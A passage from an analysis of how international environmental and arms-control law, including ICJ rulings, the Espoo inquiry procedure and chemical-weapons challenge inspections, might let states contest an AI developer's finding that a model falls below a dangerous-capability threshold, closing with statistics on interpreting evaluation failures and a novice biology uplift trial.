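The Committee found no clear breach in Ukraine's approval of the canal's first phase, because Ukraine mistakenly assumed at the time that no significant impact was likely. It also held that the commission's opinion had no retroactive effect. Under the same approach, a host state that relied on a developer's wrong finding would do nothing wrong until somebody disproved it, so nobody on the developer's side would have much reason to investigate further.

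The Committee was stricter about when a country has to warn its neighbour. It concluded that even a low likelihood of significant harm triggers the duty, so a country can stay silent only if it can exclude such harm. Many AI findings would not meet that standard. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks, and Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 only "with some uncertainty". A host state bound by the rule would have had to inform other governments in both cases, even though the developer had concluded that the model was probably below the threshold.

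The convention doesn't specify whether work must stop during an inquiry. The Committee reasoned that continuing to dig would defeat the purpose of asking experts whether digging was safe, and that Ukraine should have stopped when Romania requested the commission in August 2004. It also rejected the idea that Ukraine could take time to study the result, because an inquiry commission's opinion is a finding of fact, takes effect at once and cannot be challenged. But the Committee reached these conclusions in 2008, long after Ukraine had dredged the first phase.

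### The 2001 articles on preventing harm

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts rules for the UN, adopted 19 articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. The articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly commended them to governments in 2007 and has repeatedly put off deciding whether to turn them into one. Courts treat some of their rules, such as the basic duty to prevent significant harm, as customary law that binds every state. The time limits and the right to ask for a suspension have a much weaker legal basis.

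The articles have no list of activities and cover any lawful activity whose physical consequences risk significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state, even if the two states do not share a border. Their definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, so it suits an engineered pandemic better than the word "likely" in the Espoo Convention.

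Under Article 7, a state must base its decision to authorise such an activity on an assessment of the possible harm. If the assessment shows a risk, Article 8 requires the state to notify the states likely to be harmed and send them the technical information. It must then wait up to six months for their reply before deciding. Article 9 provides for consultations to find a solution both sides can accept, and Article 10 lists what they should weigh, including the activity's benefits and the cost of making it safer. If they fail to agree, the state can authorise the activity but must still take the other states' interests into account.

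Article 11 covers a state that was never notified, and is the closest thing in international law to a right to question a below-threshold finding. If Kenya had reasonable grounds to think that a model released in the United States put it at risk, it could send the United States a documented explanation of its concerns and ask to be notified. If the United States concluded that there was no such risk, it would have to reply within a reasonable time with documented reasons. Kenya could reject those reasons and ask for consultations, which would have to start promptly. During the consultations, it could ask the United States to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", to suspend the activity for a reasonable period, though that qualifier leaves plenty of room for refusal.

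The United States could not answer just by forwarding the developer's system card, because the reasons it gives must support its own finding. Someone in the US government would need to have examined the developer's work. Article 14 lets a state withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, but the state must cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can.

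If the two sides cannot agree within six months on how to settle their dispute, either can demand a fact-finding commission under Article 19. Its members are chosen in much the same way as those of an Espoo inquiry, and the states must consider its report in good faith. When several states complain together and each nominates a member, the other side can nominate an equal number, so even thirty complaining governments could not outnumber it on the commission.

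### Assessing the risk before building

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has made part of this scheme binding on all states. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about two mills that Uruguay had authorised on their shared border river, one of which was built. The Court held that a state must carry out an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. It left the content of the assessment to each state's own law, as long as the assessment suits the size and nature of the project.

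Argentina won on procedure because Uruguay had authorised the mills without first informing a joint river commission, which a 1975 treaty obliged it to do. It lost on substance because it could not show that the mill was polluting the river. Argentina blamed the mill for a bloom of algae in February 2009, but the Court found the connection unproven. The Court also rejected Argentina's argument that a precautionary approach should put the burden of proof on Uruguay, although it expected Uruguay to supply the evidence it held.

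The Court also held that Uruguay could not build while the two governments were negotiating under the treaty, but that once the negotiating period had ended it could build at its own risk, even with a lawsuit pending. The Court did not order the mill to close. It treated its declaration that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform as sufficient satisfaction for Argentina.

Five years later the Court dealt with a dispute over a road that Costa Rica had started building in December 2010 along the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. About 108 kilometres of the planned route followed the river. Nicaragua complained that earth from the construction was washing into the river and that Costa Rica had never assessed the danger. Costa Rica replied that it had made a preliminary assessment and concluded that the road posed no significant risk.

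Under the judgment of December 2015, a state must first find out whether an activity poses a risk of significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must make a full assessment before work starts, and if that confirms the risk, it must notify and consult its neighbour. Costa Rica produced no evidence that it had made the preliminary assessment, so the Court looked at the facts itself. It found that the road had posed a risk because of its length, the protected wetland downstream and how close it ran to the river, and that Costa Rica should have made a full assessment. The study Costa Rica completed in 2013 came too late, and the Court rejected Costa Rica's claim that an emergency excused it from the duty.

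Nicaragua still failed to prove significant harm, since the road accounted for at most about 2 per cent of the sediment in the river. The Court also declined to decide whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because Costa Rica had never done the assessment on which that duty depends.

The Court heard this case together with Costa Rica's complaint about Nicaragua's dredging of the same river. Nicaragua had studied the effects of the dredging beforehand, and the evidence before the Court supported its view that the programme posed no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica, so no full assessment was needed. A negative finding can thus survive review if there is a record behind it and the facts support it. An AI developer could easily meet the first condition, and a reviewer could quickly check it. A host state that had never examined the developer's finding would be in Costa Rica's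 position, with nothing to show the Court.

### Reviewing a claim to be doing science

*Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) concerned Japan's whaling programme in the Southern Ocean. The international whaling convention lets a government permit the killing of whales for scientific research, and Japan had relied on this provision. Australia argued that the programme was in fact commercial whaling. Japan answered that the decision to issue permits was its own.

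The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, without deciding whether the research was good science or simply accepting Japan's opinion. The plan called for about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. In seven seasons Japan killed a total of 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and its catch of minkes fell far below the target, yet it still claimed that the research was on course. Japan could not explain convincingly how it had chosen the sample sizes or show that it had seriously studied non-lethal methods. Since 2005 the programme had produced two peer-reviewed papers, based on data from nine whales.

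The Court ruled 12 to 4 that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. Judge Hisashi Owada, who dissented, thought the Court had gone too far into matters that the convention leaves to the state's judgement. Japan started a new Antarctic programme in 2015, then left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters.

This standard would suit an AI finding fairly well, because a reviewer can apply it without deciding whether the model is dangerous. The reviewer would ask whether the tests could have shown what the developer claims, and whether the developer adjusted its conclusions when a test did not go as planned. A developer that said it was testing whether a model can replace a rare expert, and then relied on an automated quiz, would face the same sort of criticism as Japan did over its sample sizes. The standard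 is looser than the one in the WTO's apples dispute, where the reviewers followed the reasoning step by step.

### Due diligence in the climate opinion

In July 2025 the Court gave an advisory opinion on climate change, which the General Assembly had requested at Vanuatu's initiative. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they are authoritative statements of the law. The Court unanimously held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the climate, even though the harm comes from countless sources and reaches every country.

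Under the opinion, the due diligence required of a state depends on its means, the available science and the seriousness of the risk. For the climate, the Court called the standard "stringent". A state can break its duty by failing to regulate private companies whose emissions do the damage. A precautionary approach also applies, so scientific uncertainty alone does not excuse delay.

Much of this would carry over to AI. The duty would demand the most from the United States, the host state, because it has more means to examine frontier models than any other government. But on climate, the Court could rely on decades of reports whose main findings governments had approved. The UN's scientific panel on AI, by contrast, has published only its first report, and experts disagree about how much a model helps somebody trying to build a weapon.

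### Consent, proof and delay

The Court can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, either in general or in a treaty that covers the matter. Germany, Australia, Kenya and Barbados have accepted its jurisdiction in general, with exceptions. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it. Barbados or Australia could therefore bring a case about an American model only if the United States agreed or an existing treaty covered the matter. Even under the Espoo Convention, the Court can hear a dispute only between members that have separately accepted its jurisdiction or arbitration.

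A state that reaches the Court must prove a danger that may not have materialised. Hungary tried to do this in the 1990s, after it abandoned a joint project with Czechoslovakia to build dams at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros because it feared for the Danube's water and wildlife. The Court held in 1997 that the dangers Hungary described were uncertain and long-term, and so could not excuse it from the treaty for the project. The Court saw no need to decide which side's science was better. *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms* criticises this, and the judges' failure to appoint their own experts even though they visited the site. More than two decades after the judgment, Hungary and Slovakia had still not agreed on what to do.

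The Court can order interim measures, which are temporary restrictions that apply while it decides a case, but only against a real and imminent risk of irreparable damage. It refused Argentina's request for them in 2006 and Nicaragua's request over Costa Rica's border road in 2013. Without them, the disputed activity usually continues during the case. A state would struggle to show that an uncertain risk of catastrophe from an AI model was imminent until it was too late to prevent the harm.

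| Dispute | Request or suit | Decision | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystroe Canal (inquiry) | August 2004 | July 2006 | Ukraine largely completed the first phase |
| Gabčíkovo dams | 1993 | 1997 | Slovakia operated the power plant on the diverted river |
| Pulp mills | May 2006 | April 2010 | The mill opened in November 2007 |
| Antarctic whaling | May 2010 | March 2014 | Japan's fleet hunted every season |
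| Costa Rica's road | December 2011 | December 2015 | Construction had begun a year before the suit |

An inquiry commission was the quickest of these, although it exceeded its four-month limit. AI models are released so quickly that even a commission that met the limit might report on a model that had already been replaced.

### Who is downstream of a model

The states downstream on a river are easy to identify, but a pathogen made with a model's help could emerge in any country, whether or not the model was ever on sale there. The Espoo Convention excludes impacts "exclusively of a global nature". That phrase fits climate change better than an outbreak, which starts in one place and harms some countries more than others, but a host state could still argue the point for months. Under the 2001 articles, nearly every state would probably be "likely to be affected" by a model that made biological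 weapons much easier to build, so the United States would have to notify and consult almost the whole world.

The Court has begun to loosen the requirement that a state show damage of its own. Australia won its case against Japan's whaling in the Southern Ocean without proving any injury to itself. In 2022 the Court confirmed that The Gambia could sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya, because every party to the Genocide Convention has a legal interest in seeing it obeyed. The climate opinion applies the same idea to the duty to protect the climate. Any state can demand that a breach stop, but only an injured state can claim compensation for itself, and it must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. Nobody has yet established that the duty to prevent AI catastrophes is owed to all states in this way. If it were, Kenya would not have to explain why the outbreak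 would reach Nairobi.

Another difficulty is that the Espoo Convention covers activities that need a decision from a public authority, and the 2001 articles likewise assume that a state authorises whatever is dangerous. Ukraine approved its canal and Uruguay its mills. No American agency has to approve a frontier model before it goes on sale, so a neighbour has no official decision to contest, only the company's. Under customary law, the absence of any approval could itself be the failure of due diligence. An objecting state would then be challenging the American system for regulating AI rather than the finding on a particular model, which is a much larger dispute.

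A canal also harms the delta directly, while an AI model does this kind of harm mostly through people who misuse it. The no-harm rule can cover harm by private wrongdoers. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the Court held that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, and found Albania responsible for not warning British warships about mines in its waters. But Albania must have known about the mines, and the attacker in an AI case might live in a third country or in the country attacked. The host state would have contributed the model and a mistaken assurance that it was not dangerous enough to matter.

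Several scholars think existing law reaches this far. Talita Dias and Rashmin Sagoo argued in *Just Security* in 2024 that governments should start from existing international law when they regulate AI. Dias and Antonio Coco had earlier written in the *European Journal of International Law* that the no-harm rule and the *Corfu Channel* principle apply to harm done through computer networks, as part of a patchwork of protective duties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the article that cites the WTO's asbestos ruling, derives a duty to regulate AI from the precautionary principle combined with the right to life.

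Critics mainly object to applying rules about smoke and rivers to computers. Eric Talbot Jensen and Sean Watts warned in the Texas Law Review in 2017 that a duty of due diligence in cyberspace could make conflicts worse, because a state that accused another of neglecting it might feel entitled to retaliate. Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, argued in 2020 that cyberspace is too private and decentralised for the rule to be carried over from environmental law. Britain and the United States said in 2021 that they had not found enough state practice to show that a general duty of this kind binds governments online. These statements concern hacking, and a government could argue that a model release is different because a known company plans it in advance at a known address. But the United States, the most important host state, has already taken the position it would need to answer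 an objection based on a cyberattack.

The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion without American consent, as it did on climate change. The climate opinion came 28 months after the request. An opinion on AI could establish whether a host state must examine a developer's finding and share its reasons with other states, but the judges would be unlikely to say whether a particular model had crossed a danger threshold.

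## Inspections that one state can demand of another

An inquiry commission works mostly from documents that the two governments hand over. Some arms-control treaties also let a suspicious government have inspectors sent into another country, which is called a challenge inspection. A government that doubted a below-threshold finding would want a similar right, to get access to the developer's records. The value of that right depends largely on who can stop an inspection, and the treaties differ sharply on this.

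### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit the plants that members declare. Challenge inspections are mainly for places that a government has not declared. Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory, including private companies. The other government has no right to refuse.

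A government that doubts another state's compliance should first ask that state to explain. The other state then has ten days to reply with enough information to settle the matter. The government can also skip this step and request an inspection immediately. Its request must give the site, the provision it thinks the other state has broken and the information behind its suspicion.

The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if 31 members, three quarters of the total, vote against the request because they consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused cannot vote. If both have seats, 39 members remain, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them support it, abstain or stay away, a number that a small country with few allies could reach.

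The OPCW tells the inspected state which site it will visit at least 12 hours before the team lands. Under *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a treaty annex published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the state then has 12 hours from the landing to start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and 36 hours to bring the team to the site's perimeter. The two sides may argue about where the perimeter runs, but the team must get inside within 108 hours of landing. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the inspected state agrees. Including the notice, a government that used all its time would have at least five days to prepare.

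Inside, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see, an arrangement called managed access. The hosts can remove papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. They can limit the analysis of samples to checking whether particular banned chemicals are present. If a site has many sensitive buildings, the hosts can let the inspectors pick a certain number to enter. In return, the hosts must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever they have hidden is unrelated to the suspicion.

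Nationals of the accusing and inspected states cannot serve on the inspection team. The accusing state may send an observer. The inspected state can refuse to admit the observer, but the final report must record the refusal. The report also assesses how well the inspected state cooperated, and every member of the convention receives a copy. If the Council finds that the accusing state abused its right to demand an inspection, it considers whether that state should pay part of the cost.

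The United States accepted these rules with reservations that would matter in an AI dispute. Its 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the treaty doesn't contain. The Senate also required that no sample taken in the United States be sent to a foreign laboratory.

### Why nobody has requested one

In nearly thirty years, no government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though governments have suspected each other of violations. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that during the convention's first five years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, and Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay.

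Deterrence is the most favourable explanation for why the right has gone unused. If inspectors can arrive almost anywhere at short notice, a government may decide that a secret weapons plant isn't worth the risk. But the right didn't deter Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might be connected to his chemical programme, several times as many as he had declared.

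Governments may fear retaliation, since any state they accuse can demand an inspection in return. In October 2021, 45 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used Article IX to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia sent them questions of its own within days, and none of the 45 went on to request an inspection. A request can also expose an informant or an intercepted phone call, because the accuser has to explain its suspicion.

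A third explanation is that the inspectors might find nothing conclusive. Tucker thought they were unlikely to find filled munitions and would more probably find a pattern of oddities that each side could interpret as it liked. A badly run first inspection that failed to settle the matter could weaken the whole treaty.

The Barzah research centre near Damascus shows how this can happen. The OPCW was inspecting it under a separate decision of the Council and announced the first visit in January 2017. Syria postponed the visit on security grounds, which gave it more than a month to remove anything incriminating. The inspectors didn't see every area, and they found no violation on either of their first two visits. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed the centre anyway. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection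 Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead. But another clean report would have made the strikes much harder to justify, and the three governments must have known that.

Fear of retaliation and fear of an unclear result explain the Syrian case better than deterrence does. In an AI dispute, a state with no frontier developer to inspect would have less reason to fear retaliation in kind, though it might still worry about losing trade or access to the models. The fear of finding nothing would probably be stronger, since a failed challenge would make the developer's finding look more trustworthy.

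Several countries have practised these inspections on their own sites. British officials concluded from their exercises that some kind of access can be allowed to any building, however sensitive. They also learned not to seem too eager to help, because that made inspectors suspicious.

### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions and would let any member request an inspection to clarify whether one had taken place (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty*, 2026). It opened for signature in 1996 but isn't in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification.

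An inspection request would face a much higher hurdle under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. At least 30 of the 51 members of the test-ban treaty's Executive Council would have to vote for it within 96 hours. Twenty-two members could block it by abstaining, without claiming that it was abusive. China wanted a two-thirds majority during the negotiations, and 30 votes was a compromise. After the inspectors' first progress report, the inspection would continue unless a majority of the Council voted to end it.

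The penalties for abuse are also heavier. The Council could make the accuser pay for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council.

The nuclear test-ban treaty gives a government more help before it makes an accusation than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Members have an "equal right of verification" whatever their technical or financial means, according to the text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing to run the treaty. About 300 stations already monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles, and every member is entitled to the raw data. A government must also answer another's question about a suspicious event within 48 hours, compared with ten days under the chemical convention. Barbados could base an inspection request on the same seismic records as the United States, but it has no similar source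 of information about AI models, apart from what developers choose to publish.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material into making them. Under its standard agreement with these countries, the agency can ask for a special inspection when it doesn't have enough information to do this. Other governments can pass it intelligence, but the agency decides whether to ask for an inspection. The extra access requires the inspected state's agreement, but if the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can declare the inspection essential and urgent, and the state must then allow it.

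North Korea declared in 1992 that it had once separated about 90 grams of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis of samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite pictures showed two sites at Yongbyon that looked like stores for nuclear waste, which might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had. In February 1993 the agency's director, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea replied that they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme.

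The Board gave North Korea a month to comply. In March, North Korea announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2 to refer the matter to the UN Security Council, which in May asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it agreed to freeze its reactors in exchange for fuel oil and two new power plants. The deal put off the inspection for years, and it never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

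The International Atomic Energy Agency has requested only two special inspections, in Romania in 1992 and in North Korea in 1993. Romania's new government wanted to expose what its predecessor had done. North Korea refused, which raised suspicion because a government with nothing to hide could easily have proved it by admitting inspectors. But the agency could only report the refusal to the Security Council, which had to decide on any penalty. China could have vetoed sanctions there. A developer or host state that refused an AI inspection would likewise raise suspicion, and the objecting state would still need somebody willing to act on it.

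### The treated water at Fukushima

Japan faced foreign objections to a finding that water stored at the Fukushima nuclear plant could be released safely. After the 2011 accident, the operator, TEPCO, had to keep cooling the melted fuel, and by 2023 it had filled more than 1,000 tanks with the water. Its treatment system removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a form of hydrogen. In April 2021 the Japanese government decided to dilute the water and release it into the Pacific over several decades. TEPCO calculated that the radiation doses to people would be tiny.

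No treaty gave Japan's neighbours a right to inspect the tanks of treated water at Fukushima, so any outside check needed Japan's consent. Japan invited the IAEA to review its plan to discharge the water into the sea. The agency set up a task force with experts from 11 countries, including China and South Korea. In July 2023 it concluded that the plan was consistent with international safety standards and that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible. It said it was neither recommending nor endorsing the policy.

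China objected that the agency had not compared the release with alternatives, such as storing the water for longer, and questioned whether the treatment system would stay reliable for decades. It also distrusted the samples because TEPCO's staff had drawn the water, although the agency had watched them do it and laboratories in France, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States had checked the agency's measurements. Scientists advising the Pacific Islands Forum, whose people remember American and French bomb tests, considered TEPCO's data inadequate and wanted Japan to wait.

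TEPCO started the release on 24 August 2023, and China banned all Japanese seafood the same day. China had been Japan's largest foreign market for seafood, buying about 87 billion yen's worth in 2022. Russia followed in October. South Korea kept the older restrictions that it had successfully defended at the WTO, although its government accepted the agency's conclusions.

In September 2024 Japan and China announced that Japan would let other countries take part in additional sampling under the IAEA, and that China would gradually resume imports. In October, and again in February 2025, scientists from China, South Korea and Switzerland collected samples near the plant with the agency and took them home for analysis. China reported no abnormal results. In June 2025 it reopened its market to seafood from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures, not including Fukushima.

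The first shipment, six tonnes of scallops from Hokkaido, left in early November 2025. On 19 November China told Japan that it was halting imports again, reportedly because it needed to monitor the water further. Twelve days earlier, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a military response. The suspension was still in place at the start of 2026.

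Since the sea near Fukushima had not changed in those two weeks, the ban evidently depended on more than radioactivity. The thaw of 2024 may also have owed as much to diplomacy as to scientific evidence. But the joint sampling allowed Beijing to tell its own public that Chinese scientists had collected and tested the samples, which the agency's report had not. A government that wants to end a dispute may need evidence from its own scientists even if the scientific conclusion stays the same.

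Japan and China reached this arrangement more than a year after the release began. An affected state that objected to an AI model would want its own scientists to take part before the model's release, but the host state would have little reason to agree at that stage unless a treaty required it to.

### A draft agreement for AI

The most detailed attempt to write challenge inspections into an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In November 2025 its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a complete draft with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that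 a model poses systemic risk. Anyone who owns more than 16 top-end AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

Article XI lets any member raise a concern about another member, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The researchers halved the ten days allowed in the Chemical Weapons Convention because AI moves faster, and they think even five may be too long. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the state that raised the concern, that state can ask for a challenge inspection under Article X.

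An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, then decides by consensus. If both approve, the inspected country must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from a member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The inspected and requesting states must both accept the inspectors. No country has to allow more than 20 inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

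If Kenya suspected a hidden training run in Texas, the United States could veto the inspection of its own territory. If Kenya suspected one in a third country, either the United States or China could veto the inspection to protect an ally. The inspectors would pass their findings to the Council, and Article X doesn't guarantee Kenya a copy. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Kenya would need the support of only a small minority of the Council, the United States would have no vote on an inspection in Texas, and the report would go to every member state.

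| | What opens an inspection | Who can stop it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A request from any member | 31 of 41 Council members | None |
| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | A request and 30 votes out of 51 | 22 Council members, by withholding their votes | None |
| IAEA special inspection | A request from the agency | The inspected state, until the Board overrules it | Romania accepted, North Korea refused |
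| Draft AI agreement | A request and the consent of the United States and China | Either of the two | Proposal only |

Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they don't explain in their commentary on Article X why they dropped the convention's voting rule. They do give general reasons for a two-member Council. They regard American and Chinese participation as indispensable, and expect powerful countries to join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. They also think a small Council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They allow for adding members later, such as countries with significant power or particular leverage over AI.

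The two powers' veto over challenge inspections has some justification. The chemical convention gives its members a stronger right to demand inspections, and none of them uses it. The two powers would also still be able to check on each other, because inspectors would permanently monitor declared data centres without a vote, and each power would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the treaty's technical body learned. But the veto would make challenge inspections nearly useless against the two countries that matter most, and the other members would depend on the goodwill of the states they suspected. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on lessons from nuclear policy and reports the criticism that control by a club of advanced states can deepen divisions between countries.

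The draft would also not help a government that disputes a below-threshold finding. It limits the computing power used in training, and a developer could obey every limit while badly misjudging what its model can do. Article XIII lets the technical body test models, but mainly to decide whether the computing limits need to change. Other governments "may" learn which tests it ran and receive a summary of the results. They would get access to the model only if its owner agreed. The head of the technical body could release more if that might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction, but a dispute over a single biological threshold would probably not meet that condition.

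Even the computing limits would be hard to inspect with today's tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 technical methods of checking how people use AI chips. Cloud companies already hold billing and power records that reveal large-scale computing, although inspectors can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone. The methods that a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters on the chips, are the least developed. By one estimate that Ansari cites, building such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and putting them into enough chips would take another four years.

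### Inspecting a model

Chemical inspectors look for traces in soil, waste water and pipes. An AI model is a file of numbers that runs on computers in several places at once, and copying it leaves no such traces. Visiting a developer's offices, such as Anthropic's in San Francisco, would not be enough to examine a below-threshold finding. Inspectors would need access to the developer's test records, the staff who interpreted them, and the model itself for the tests described in the next section.

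AI inspections could still follow the order in which chemical inspectors secure a site. Chemical inspectors watch the exits first, so that nobody can remove evidence while the two sides argue over access. An AI developer could delete test logs in seconds, so its duty to preserve them would have to begin as soon as it learned of the request. The five days that a chemical plant can have before inspectors enter would be far too long. A list of model versions to inspect would take the place of the site perimeter. The inspected side might offer only the public version, while the inspectors would want the "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards.

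The inspectors would also need proof that they had the right model. The chemical convention lets inspectors use their own location equipment to confirm that their hosts have brought them to the site named in the request. When an AI developer makes its finding, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if the file changes. Inspectors could then check that the version they received has the same fingerprint. The developer would have to publish the fingerprint before the dispute, because one supplied during the dispute would not show which model the company had tested months earlier.

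Much of managed access would carry over to AI inspections. Inspectors could work on the company's premises and computers but not take away a copy of the model. The United States would almost certainly demand that restriction anyway, given the Senate's condition on chemical samples. Inspectors could choose test transcripts at random for the company to open, much as chemical inspectors choose buildings. The company could hide its training methods and its customers' data, which inspectors would usually not need.

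Managed access protects secrets that are unrelated to the question under inspection, but in a dispute over biological weapons the most dangerous information is the evidence itself. A transcript in which a model solves a difficult step in making a pathogen would show that a finding that the model was below the threshold was wrong, but it would also teach the step to anyone who read it. The IAEA faced a similar problem when it examined the former bomb programmes in South Africa and Iraq, and relied on experts from countries that already had nuclear weapons. Doing the same with AI would keep the knowledge from spreading, but it would also exclude scientists from most of the countries likely to object.

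The chemical convention's rules on reporting offer a partial solution. The final report summarises the inspectors' findings, and details of the suspected violation go into an appendix that the OPCW keeps secure. Under similar rules for AI, a complaining government would learn whether the transcripts supported the developer's finding without reading them, provided it trusted the inspectors who had read them.

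## What evidence a reviewer could test in a below-threshold finding

A below-threshold finding usually rests on tests in which a model, or people using it, failed to do something dangerous, and on an argument that this failure means the danger is small. The developer may have run too few tests, scored them too generously, tested an older version of the model or failed to bring out the model's full abilities. With the right records, a reviewer can check for each of these problems without deciding whether the model is dangerous.

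### What a run of failures can show

A single success proves that a model can do a task at least some of the time, but failures prove less because the next attempt might succeed. As a rule of thumb, if n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, which for small p is about 3/n. Sixty failures in a row are therefore consistent with a success rate as high as about 5 per cent. With few attempts, 3/n is slightly too high. After ten failures it gives 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent. A limit of 1 per cent requires about 300 failures in a row.

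A developer can run an automated test thousands of times, but not a test that takes each expert team days or weeks. Suppose ten teams try to plan a weapon with a model's help and none produces a workable plan. Even if one team in four could succeed, ten failures in a row would happen about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic reported this kind of evidence for Mythos 5.2, where no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a reviewer would first ask how many teams took part. The scores are more informative than a plain pass or fail because they indicate how far the teams were from succeeding.

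The 3/n rule also assumes that the test attempts resemble those a real attacker would make. Sixty runs with the same badly worded instruction show only that the instruction doesn't work. A real attacker may have more time or money than the test team. As the dispute over New Zealand's apples showed, whether a rate counts as small depends on how many times people will try.

### The trial with laboratory novices

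*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet, without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

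The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. In the AI group 4 of 77 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so it would be weak evidence if a developer cited it to show that AI doesn't help novices.

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and the trial was large enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected. Given the low success rate without AI, the researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a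 tripling, to about 17 per cent. Those figures are for a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. On the more common two-sided test, which can also detect whether AI makes people worse, a trial of this size reaches the customary 80 per cent power only if about 22 per cent of the AI group succeed, more than three times the rate without AI.

Once a trial has results, the range of effects compatible with them is more informative than the trial's statistical power. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut these novices' chances of success by about three quarters or multiplied them by about 2.6. The trial therefore found no effect on the main measure but did not rule one out. It is evidence against an effect much larger than 2.6 times, for these people and these models.

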